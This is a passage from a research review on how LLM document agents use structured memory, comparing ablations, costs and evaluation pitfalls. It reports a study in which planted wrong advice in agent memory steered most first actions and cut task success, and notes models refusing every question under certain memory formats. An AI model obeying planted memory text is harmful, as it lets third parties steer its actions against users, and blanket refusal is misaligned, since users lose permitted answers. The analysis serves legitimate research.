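| 1889 | 73 | 63 | 73 | 63 |
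| 1879 | 73 | 73 | 73 | 63 |

No single row separates all the possibilities, but the three together do.

With SLEUTH or LongHarness, the original passage with the 1889 date would still be in the history. An agent that answered 63 might have ignored its memory, or it might have noticed the conflict and sensibly trusted the source. The researcher should run the test again with the date changed in the history too. If the answer then becomes 73, the agent was reading the passage.

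*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) sets out a similar test for small models, with 300 hand-checked scenarios. In some scenarios, the model can only guess unless it has the stored fact. In others, a tool always returns the correct value, and the memory contains nothing relevant, the correct value, an outdated value, or both values. The main measure is how often the model answers with the outdated value.

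An agent that follows a changed entry is faithful to its memory, but it may also trust that memory too readily. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, gave web-browsing agents advice that was plausible but wrong for the task, presented as a memory of past experience. Across five models, 63 to 72% of the agents' first actions followed the bad advice. The table compares the agents' success on tasks where they followed the advice with their success on the same tasks without memory.

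| Model | Without memory | After following bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 23.4% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 38.1% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49.0% | 23.5% |

The models that did best without memory dropped the most, because all five ended up at a similarly low level. Only the drops for Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B were statistically clear. Chen, Bai and Yuille picked these 77 tasks partly because memory affected their outcomes, which probably exaggerates the effect.

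They therefore built a second set of 231 tasks without selecting them that way. Bad advice shown at every step lowered success by 10 to 26 points in the four models they report, while good advice raised it by 25 to 31. Advice about an unrelated task changed success by less than three points, so the content mattered, not just the extra text. Moving the memory from the system prompt to the end of each page description made almost no difference.

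Warning the agent to verify before acting helped only partly. With Qwen3.5-27B, the warning reduced the damage from bad advice by 17 points, but it also reduced the benefit from good advice by 11 points. The agent became more reluctant to follow any memory.

These results show that text in a memory can control what an agent does, but they don't measure how often this happens with document agents. The memories were instructions about what to do and what to avoid, and an agent may treat "click this button" differently from a fact like "Lorne was born in 1889".

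### Replacing the names

A researcher can test whether an agent is answering from its training by replacing the names of people and places throughout the source and the question, then running the agent again from the start. If accuracy falls, some of the earlier answers probably came from training. Unfamiliar names could also make the text slightly harder to follow, so a small drop is weak evidence. If accuracy stays the same, the earlier accuracy didn't depend much on knowledge tied to the original names. The test doesn't show whether the agent used its memory or its history.

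Two of COSMIR's three test sets use novels with replaced names, but a model may still recognise the story. The "pale young gentleman" is Herbert Pocket from Dickens's *Great Expectations*, renamed Carter in the test, who fights Pip at Miss Havisham's house and later shares rooms with him. A model that recognised the phrase could work out that the unnamed boy was Carter before reading the chunk that identifies him. It would still need the text to learn the house's altered name. Gupta and colleagues credit COSMIR with "higher faithfulness", but the scores they report measure accuracy.

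Invented documents can show whether a model is answering from the memory or from its training, provided the facts in them are new and not just the names. Changing the facts in a real document works too. If an altered biography gives a famous person a different birth year, a model that answers with the real year got it from training.

### Following entries through ordinary runs

All these tests require extra runs with an altered memory. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, instead looked for signs of memory use in ordinary runs. They recorded a coding agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The agent used three memory systems in four configurations, with four runs of each, making 8,000 attempts in all.

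For every memory entry the agent received, a language model acting as judge compared the entry with what the agent could already see, then followed the agent's later actions. An entry counted as acted on if, for example, the agent used a specific detail that it couldn't have got from anywhere else in its context. The judge had to cite the relevant steps, and a program checked that the judge had read those steps in full.

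On average, 72 to 99% of the entries delivered together were irrelevant to the task. Of the relevant ones, 51 to 80% went unused, meaning the agents didn't act on them, mention them, or use them to look up a fuller version. Redundancy explains only part of this, because around half or more of the unused relevant entries in each system contained something new. The agents acted on just 714 entries in all, of which 421 helped, 16 did harm, 64 made no difference, and 213 had an unclear effect.

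Task outcomes showed almost none of this. The agent solved 73% of the tasks without memory, and all four configurations were within 0.4 percentage points of that rate. The agent still failed in 23% of the runs in which an entry helped, and it succeeded in 5 of the 16 runs in which using an entry did harm.

The memory entries came mostly from other tasks, whereas a document agent's notes are about the current question and should be far more relevant. The method also can't detect an entry that influenced the agent without leaving a trace. Xu and colleagues say their results describe observed behaviour, not what would have happened without the memory.

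Their standard of proof would be hard to apply to SLEUTH or LongHarness, because an evidence entry in those systems repeats a passage that is usually still in the history. An action that matches the entry could equally have come from the passage. Finding out which one the agent used would require an experiment that changes one and leaves the other as it was.

### Testing evidence and inference separately

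No published test of this kind seems to exist for a document agent whose memory separates evidence from inference. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study and looks at agents that learn from earlier tasks. Some of these agents keep both raw records of past runs and short lessons that a model has drawn from them. The records are roughly like evidence and the lessons like inference.

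Zhao and colleagues tampered with the records and the lessons separately. They emptied the records, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with records from unrelated tasks. They emptied or garbled the lessons, replaced them with irrelevant ones, or filled the space with meaningless characters. On most tasks, emptying the records or replacing them with unrelated ones lowered performance substantially, while tampering with the lessons changed little. The same pattern appeared in larger and newer models.

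Agents ignored the lessons even in ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons and no records. Removing the lessons made it worse at web tasks, but it did about as well when they were replaced with irrelevant text or strings of symbols. The agent evidently benefited from having something in that part of the prompt, whatever its content. Comparing an agent only with and without a memory field could therefore wrongly suggest that it uses what the entries say.

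In question answering, by contrast, tampering with the memory had little effect. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on 100 questions each from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Intact memories gave exact-match scores of 62 and 48, and no tampering with either kind of memory moved the first score by more than three points or the second by more than five. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model's existing knowledge. A record of answering one question is also unlikely to help much in answering another.

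The asymmetry may not carry over to document agents. If it did, the inference field might have little effect, because the agent would work from the evidence each time. But Zhao and colleagues found that many lessons were too vague to guide an action, whereas an entry like "the designer was 63" directly answers the question. The danger with such an entry may instead be that the agent copies it without looking at the evidence.

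Links to the evidence help protect against that if the agent follows them. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* describes a system that links every lesson to the run it came from and prompts the agent to open that run when a lesson is unclear, conflicts with another or comes from a failure. In three simulated text worlds, the agent opened a source in 22% of its attempts at easy tasks and 44% at hard ones. It scored higher than an agent with the same lessons and no sources, and its lead was larger in the runs where it opened a source. The agent chose when to do so, however, so those runs may have differed in other ways. The log does record when the agent consulted the evidence, which can't be determined from the links alone.

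## Measuring whether the separation improves accuracy

Each of the four main systems is more accurate than the systems its designers chose for comparison, according to their own results. These results compare whole designs that differ in several ways besides memory. Ablations are a closer test of whether keeping evidence apart from inference helps, but no published ablation changes only that separation.

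### Comparisons between whole systems

Both systems in each row use the same model.

| System | Compared with | Questions | Model | System's score | Other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COSMIR | Chain of Agents | Free-form questions on novels, from HELMET | GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 47.6 |
| SLEUTH | ReAct | MuSiQue, four hops | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.1% | 42.0% |
| MARDoc | DocAgent | MMLongBench-Doc | Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.1% | 48.3% |
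| LongHarness | Claude Code | OfficeQA Pro, first version | GLM-5.3-Flash | 60.2% | 48.1% |
| LongHarness | Codex | OfficeQA Pro, second version | GLM-5.3-Flash | 61.1% | 42.2% |

COSMIR's scores here measure overlap with the wording of the reference answer, from 0 to 100. The others are percentages of correct answers.

COSMIR has the smallest lead. Gupta and colleagues tested three models on three sets of questions, and COSMIR did better than Chain of Agents in all nine comparisons. Each cell gives the Chain of Agents score first:

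| Model | Novels, free-form | Novels, multiple choice | Books and film scripts, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.6 → 50.7 | 86.0 → 87.3 | 35.3 → 37.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40.5 → 43.6 | 72.5 → 74.2 | 29.2 → 31.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 → 40.8 | 65.1 → 65.9 | 29.5 → 31.1 |

The multiple-choice percentages are consistent with a set of 229 questions, in which case COSMIR's gains there would be three, four and two more correct answers. Gupta and colleagues suggest the answer options already give both systems enough context to find the right evidence.

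Reading the whole text mattered more than the form of the notes. On the first set, GPT-4.1 scored 36.1 when it read the text cut to 128,000 tokens. Chain of Agents, which uses free-text summaries, scored 11.6 points higher, and COSMIR added another 3.1. Those 3.1 points also include any effect of COSMIR's planner, its three-step routine and its growing list of facts.

SLEUTH's lead over ReAct on four-hop questions is much larger, at 11.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.3). Within MuSiQue, the lead is about the same at two, three and four hops, though Liu presents it as growing with difficulty, from about 5 points on HotpotQA to 11 on four-hop questions.

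The wording of the answers may be part of the explanation. Exact match gives no credit for a correct answer with extra words, and SLEUTH's prompt requires the agent to copy its answer word for word from a recorded fact. The last column below uses a score that gives partial credit for shared words.

| Questions | SLEUTH's lead in exact match | SLEUTH's lead with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.9 | 3.7 |
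| MuSiQue, two hops | 11.9 | 6.6 |
| MuSiQue, three hops | 11.7 | 8.0 |
| MuSiQue, four hops | 11.1 | 11.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 3.3 | 1.6 |

With partial credit, SLEUTH's lead over ReAct does grow with the number of hops. Nearly half of its exact-match lead on two-hop questions seems to come from how the answers are worded. Wording doesn't explain the lead on four-hop questions, but SLEUTH also had its commitment trigger on those questions and ReAct did not, so the trigger may explain some of that lead.

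MARDoc led DocAgent by 8.8 points on MMLongBench-Doc and 8.9 on DocBench, another set of questions about long documents. With a smaller model, the leads were 6.1 and 5.2 points. MARDoc also uses a different document parser and two additional tools. When Chen and colleagues gave DocAgent MARDoc's outline and tools, its accuracy rose by 2.0 points, leaving a gap of nearly seven points. The remaining gap reflects the whole three-agent loop, including the Reflector's feedback, as well as the memory.

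For LongHarness, Huang and colleagues ran each complete harness three times with GLM-5.3-Flash. The averages, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets, are:

| Harness | OfficeQA Pro, first version | OfficeQA Pro, second version |
|---|---|---|
| LongHarness | 59.9% (59.4–60.2) | 59.6% (58.9–61.1) |
| Codex | 46.6% (45.9–47.4) | 41.1% (36.7–44.4) |
| Claude Code | 49.4% (48.1–51.1) | 32.6% (27.8–35.6) |

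LongHarness's lead is much larger than the variation between runs, but it depends on the model. With Qwen3.8-Flash on the second version, LongHarness scored 51.1% and Codex 50.0%, a difference of one answer. The lead also shrinks when the task supplies the relevant documents. On AA-LCR, where each question comes with about 99,000 tokens of text, LongHarness averaged 84.0% and Claude Code 80.3%. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 80.0% with no harness, although a different organisation graded that run.

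The harnesses also give the model different tools. In Codex and Claude Code, the model explores the files with shell commands, while in LongHarness it has a ranked search, limited reads and a calculator.

### Removing SLEUTH's fields

Liu tested versions of SLEUTH with parts of the memory missing. These are exact-match percentages for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Memory | HotpotQA | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
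|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 60.2 | 54.6 | 52.0 | 42.0 | 73.1 |
| Unstructured notes | 57.6 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 41.7 | 71.8 |
| Facts | 62.3 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 49.9 | 74.5 |
| Facts and hypotheses | 62.6 | 61.3 | 60.1 | 48.9 | 75.0 |
| Facts and open questions | 60.9 | 61.3 | 59.1 | 47.7 | 74.0 |
| All three | 66.1 | 66.5 | 63.7 | 53.1 | 76.4 |

Unstructured notes did no better than no notes, while a list of facts with sources gained about eight points on four-hop questions. We can't credit the list with that gain without knowing whether the version with notes followed the same answer rules, and the paper is inconsistent about this. In the main results, Liu says all the reduced versions share SLEUTH's commitment trigger and copying rule. But an appendix mentions the shared rules only for versions with a facts field, and elsewhere Liu describes the notes version as simply ReAct with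 a scratchpad.

The second account is more plausible because both rules need recorded facts. If the notes version had neither rule, the eight points include the effect of both rules.

A cleaner comparison is between the unstructured notes and full SLEUTH without the trigger. On four-hop questions, where wording matters little, this version of SLEUTH scored 49.1%, still seven points above the notes. This is fairly good evidence that a structured memory helps. The result also shows how much the trigger contributes, since the full memory without it did slightly worse than facts alone with it.

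The evidence for a separate inference field is mixed. When Liu added hypotheses to a memory that held only facts, exact match changed by −1.0 to +0.5 points across the five sets. When the memory already had facts and open questions, adding hypotheses raised exact match by 2.4 to 5.4 points. An inference field seems to help when the agent also uses it to decide what to look up next.

The full memory's advantage on the larger sets is unlikely to be due to chance. On HotpotQA's 7,405 questions, it got about 280 more right than facts alone. The four-hop result is much less certain, with 13 more right out of 405. On 73 of those 405 questions, either SLEUTH or ReAct was right and the other was wrong. If the full memory and facts alone differed on as many, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −1 to +7 percentage points.

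These versions differ in what the agent records, so they don't test the separation itself. An agent that keeps only facts still draws conclusions in its reasoning, but it has no field to store them in. To test the separation, Liu would have needed a version that kept facts and hypotheses together in one unlabelled list.

### Replacing MARDoc's two memories with a summary

Chen and colleagues came closer to that test. In their ablation, the Refiner wrote both memories, only one of them, or a plain-text summary of the search. The table gives accuracy on the 1,082 questions of MMLongBench-Doc, split by where the evidence lies.

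| Refiner's output | One page | Several pages | Unanswerable | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and reasoning | 61.6% | 43.8% | 69.1% | 57.1% |
| Evidence only | 59.1% | 40.6% | 69.3% | 55.0% |
| Reasoning only | 59.4% | 42.2% | 64.7% | 54.9% |
| Plain summary | 57.9% | 39.4% | 66.4% | 53.7% |

The two memories together beat the summary by 3.4 points overall and by 4.4 on questions whose evidence spans several pages. Chen and colleagues conclude that the Reasoning Memory helps connect facts from different pages, and that the Evidence Memory helps the Reflector recognise when a question has no answer. The results in the table fit both conclusions. On unanswerable questions, the summary did better than the Reasoning Memory alone, although Chen and colleagues describe it as the worst version on every measure.

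The gaps are small, given that they come from a single run and the model's output is somewhat random. If two versions disagreed on a fifth of the questions, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 2.7 points either way. The full memory's lead over the summary would just exceed that, but its lead over either memory alone would not.

The label "reasoning only" is also misleading. In the published example about trade with China, the reasoning steps repeat the percentage and the number of respondents, along with the pages they came from. If the Refiner did the same when it wrote only the Reasoning Memory, that memory still contained the evidence and lacked only a second copy of it.

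The summary differs from the two memories in more than the separation. The usual prompt also requires sources and numbered steps. Chen and colleagues don't publish the prompt for the summary or report its length. The summary may have lost accuracy because it left out sources, skipped a step or contained fewer facts.

### Removing parts of LongHarness

Huang and colleagues tested five reduced versions of LongHarness with GLM-5.3-Flash. The first version of OfficeQA Pro has 133 questions and the second has 90, so the percentages convert to numbers of correct answers.

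| Version of LongHarness | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 80 (60.2%) | 55 (61.1%) |
| Agent can add evidence but not revise it | 75 (56.4%) | 46 (51.1%) |
| No evidence bank or conclusion state | 74 (55.6%) | 48 (53.3%) |
| Both, but no instruction to search for gaps | 74 (55.6%) | 48 (53.3%) |
| Evidence bank only | 73 (54.9%) | 51.7% |
| Evidence bank with free-text notes for conclusions | 71 (53.4%) | 48 (53.3%) |

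The 51.7% is listed without a count because no whole number of correct answers out of 90 gives that percentage. Two runs with 46 and 47 correct would average 51.7%, but the paper doesn't mention a second run.

Even without the evidence bank and conclusion state, the agent beat the other harnesses. On the first version of the benchmark, it was 10 answers ahead of Claude Code, while the full system was 16 ahead. On the second, it was 10 ahead of Codex, and the full system was 17 ahead. About three fifths of LongHarness's lead therefore remains without the structured memory, and probably comes from its tools, prompt and limits.

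The version with both states but no instruction to search for gaps is the best test of the separation. It kept evidence and conclusions apart but scored the same as the version with neither state. The exact match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that separate fields do little for accuracy until the agent uses them to direct its search. SLEUTH's hypotheses also helped only when combined with open questions.

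The free-text ablation tests whether the inference field needs a structure, not whether evidence and inference should be kept apart, because the agent still had a separate evidence bank. The agent could write the same kinds of things in its notes, including open questions and references to evidence, but it got nine fewer answers right on the first version and seven fewer on the second. This seems to show that structured conclusions help.

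Huang and colleagues also don't say whether the free-text version kept the instruction to search for gaps. If it didn't, it would be fairer to compare it with the version that had both states but also lacked that instruction. Structured conclusions would then add three correct answers on the first version of the benchmark and none on the second.

Each reduced version ran only once, so the nine-answer gap could be due to chance. If the full system was right on 13 questions that the free-text version got wrong, and wrong on 4 that the free-text version got right, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 5% of the time. If there were more than 17 questions that only one version got right, the same gap would no longer pass the usual 5% threshold. Huang and colleagues don't report how many there were.

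Combining the two versions of the benchmark gives a gap of 16 answers out of 223. That would pass the threshold if the systems disagreed on no more than about a quarter of the questions, so the full system is probably better. The repeated runs support this, because LongHarness's score hardly moved. But the 61.1% on the second version was the best of three runs, and using the average instead cuts the lead over free-text notes there from 7.8 points to 6.3.

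The results for storing evidence without conclusions seem to conflict. In SLEUTH, a list of facts gave most of the gain over ReAct, while in LongHarness, an evidence bank without conclusions did slightly worse than no memory. One likely reason is that SLEUTH's facts came with the trigger and the copying rule. The no-memory version of LongHarness kept its other components, so the evidence bank had less to add.

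### What the extra accuracy costs

For SLEUTH, Liu reports tokens and price for several versions. These figures are averages per four-hop question:

| Memory | Tokens | Price relative to ReAct | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 50,786 | 1.00 | 42.0% |
| Unstructured notes | 61,604 | 1.29 | 41.7% |
| Facts | 52,751 | 1.06 | 49.9% |
| Facts and hypotheses | 56,272 | 1.12 | 48.9% |
| All three | 65,751 | 1.33 | 53.1% |

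The price rises faster than the number of tokens because providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. On HotpotQA, where searches are short, the full memory costs 50% more than ReAct.

Facts alone are the best value, since they provide about 70% of the four-hop gain at 6% higher cost. The other two fields add 3.2 points and raise the price by a further quarter. Extra tokens don't improve accuracy by themselves, since the unstructured notes cost nearly as much as the full memory and gained nothing. Reflexion, a method in which the agent reviews a failed attempt and tries again, cost twice as much as ReAct and scored 42.2%.

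MARDoc scored higher than DocAgent but used about a fifth more tokens and took about a third more time per question. Chen and colleagues don't report tokens or time for the version with a plain summary, so we don't know how much of the increase comes from the two memories themselves.

Gupta and colleagues say COSMIR has a "comparable cost" to Chain of Agents, but they don't report measurements of tokens or time. The claim is plausible for price, because only one of COSMIR's three calls per chunk reads the text. But the calls must run one after another, so COSMIR is probably slower.

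LongHarness has no published token or time figures either, only turn counts. On the first version of OfficeQA Pro, the median was 22 turns for LongHarness, 21 for Claude Code and 19 for Codex. On the second version, the medians were 30, 116 and 43, respectively. LongHarness avoids some long searches, but turn counts are a poor measure of tokens or time because the history that the model rereads grows with each turn.

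### An earlier comparison of ways to store text

Researchers were already comparing forms of memory before these four systems appeared. Zeng, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Structural Memory of LLM Agents*, stored the same documents in four forms:

- **Chunks:** stretches of the original text.
- **Triples:** two things and the relation between them, such as "Moneybomb; coined in; 2007".
- **Atomic facts:** short sentences that each contain one piece of information.
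- **Summaries:** condensed versions of a whole document.

A fifth version combined all four. GPT-4o-mini then answered about 200 questions from each of six datasets, using what a search of the memory returned. The table gives partial-credit scores for three of the datasets, from runs using a search method that rewrites the query several times.

| Form | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
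| Chunks | 79.1 | 56.8 | 30.9 |
| Triples | 78.8 | 55.9 | 21.7 |
| Atomic facts | 81.3 | 57.6 | 28.3 |
| Summaries | 78.1 | 53.1 | 31.8 |
| All four | 82.1 | 61.4 | 28.4 |

The pooled memory did best on the two sets of multi-hop questions, but summaries and chunks both beat it on NarrativeQA, whose questions are about books and film scripts. Triples did badly there, probably because reducing a story to pairs of things and the relations between them leaves out a lot. Each set had only 200 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

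Zeng and colleagues also compared answering from the stored entries with using the entries to find the original documents and answering from those. The entries worked better for HotpotQA and for conversations, while the original documents worked better for tasks that need a lot of context. For long texts, a source link may therefore improve accuracy as well as make an answer easier to check, if the agent opens the source before answering.

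All four forms restate a source, so the study doesn't cover conclusions that the agent draws for itself. A later comparison, *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), used 51 hard problems, such as tracking a changing state, that require organised notes. Two systems that let a model manage its memory did well, while one that only searched past messages did poorly even when it could retrieve 20 results. This supports organising memory, but the comparison didn't test separating evidence from inference.

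### How presentation can distort the result

A model can score very differently on the same facts depending on how its memory presents them. In *RENDER*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same conversations and questions, but varied whether the record came as plain sentences, summaries, typed records or the raw conversation. The choice of form changed a model's accuracy by 25 to 49 points. Some of that difference came from content, since the summaries kept only the first few messages of each session.

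Presentation alone accounted for some of the difference in accuracy. Three models refused every question, and so scored 0%, when given a formal record that contained the resolved answer and fields specifying when to decline to answer. One of them, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 77% when given the same answer with a shorter instruction and without those fields.

Size limits also affect the result. The full conversation beat the formal records for all nine models, but when Si and colleagues cut the conversation to roughly its last 800 words, a simplified record beat it by 42 to 73 points. The cut had often removed the answer, which the record still contained. A comparison between a structured memory and free-text notes could similarly favour either one, depending on how much space each is allowed.

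Plain-language entries averaged 69.8% on HotpotQA, and typed records averaged 62.7%. That seven-point loss is as large as most effects in the ablations of SLEUTH, MARDoc and LongHarness. A structured memory could therefore benefit from separating evidence from inference and still lose accuracy because its notation is hard to read.

Errors in the test can be even larger. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) reports an apparent gain of 37 points from memory on multiple-choice questions. The researchers then found that they had fixed a bug in how the chosen letter was read from the answers, but only for one of the two versions being compared. When the same program read both versions' answers, the gain was one point. In all their earlier ablations, neither version had used memory, because the system stored notes but never read them.

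Their results also varied widely from run to run. On two multi-hop datasets, the 95% range was about 9 to 10 points either way, and every difference between designs that they had planned to report was smaller than that. This near-null result for memory in one system concerns notes that persist between tasks, so it doesn't count directly against separating evidence from inference within a task.

### The missing experiment

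No published study seems to have compared the same entries with and without evidence separated from inference, under the same answer rules and token budget. *Belief Memory* (2026) includes the closest test in method, an ablation on an agent that stores several possible conclusions about a thing and gives each a probability. Hiding the probabilities while keeping every conclusion lowered the agent's success rate on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 59.9% to 51.8%. This suggests that labels on stored conclusions can matter, but the ablation did not test labels that distinguish evidence from inference.

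A simple version of the experiment would start from finished memories:

1. Run an agent with a structured memory on a large set of questions, and save the memory from each run.
2. Make three copies of each memory with identical sentences. One has evidence and inference under separate headings. One has everything in a single list, in the order the agent wrote it. One divides the sentences at random under two neutral headings.
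3. Give each copy to a fresh call to the model, with the same question and answer rules and nothing else.
4. Mark all the answers with the same program, and repeat the whole test several times.

The random division tests whether the model benefits from correct sorting or merely from having two shorter lists. Zhao and colleagues found that agents did about as well with meaningless text in place of their stored lessons, which shows why this control is worth including.

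Source links and dependency links show which entries are evidence and which are inferences, even in a single list, so researchers should run the test with and without links. If the headings help only when the links are missing, a designer could keep a single list with links without losing accuracy. Phrases such as "we can infer" also identify inferences, so researchers would have to remove them from all three copies.

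This version tests only how the model reads a memory. The division may also change what the agent writes down and searches for, so a second version should run two agents from the start, one with two fields and one with a single list of the same kind of entries. Both would need the same tools, memory limit, stopping rule, format check and instruction to search for whatever is missing. Researchers should check the log to confirm that each agent updated and read its memory.

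The number of questions needed depends on how often the two versions disagree. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, it is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.84 (*p* − *d*²) / *d*²

where *d* is the difference in accuracy and *p* is the share of questions that exactly one version gets right. SLEUTH and ReAct split 18% of the four-hop questions. At that rate, detecting a difference of three points takes about 1,560 questions. MuSiQue's 2,417 validation questions would be enough, but the 223 questions in the two versions of OfficeQA Pro could reliably reveal only a difference of about eight points.

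The choice of questions matters as much as their number. The separation should help most when the memory contains a wrong guess, because an agent that can recognise the guess as its own has a reason to check it. Wrong guesses may be too rare on clean Wikipedia paragraphs to affect the average, so researchers could plant them. For the invented Harrow Bridge, they could remove the record that the Tarn mill closed in December 1952 from the evidence and add the inference that it closed in 1942 because the region's other mills did. They could then let the agent reopen the source, and compare how often it looks up the closing date before answering when the guess is under its own heading and when it is in a single list with the evidence.
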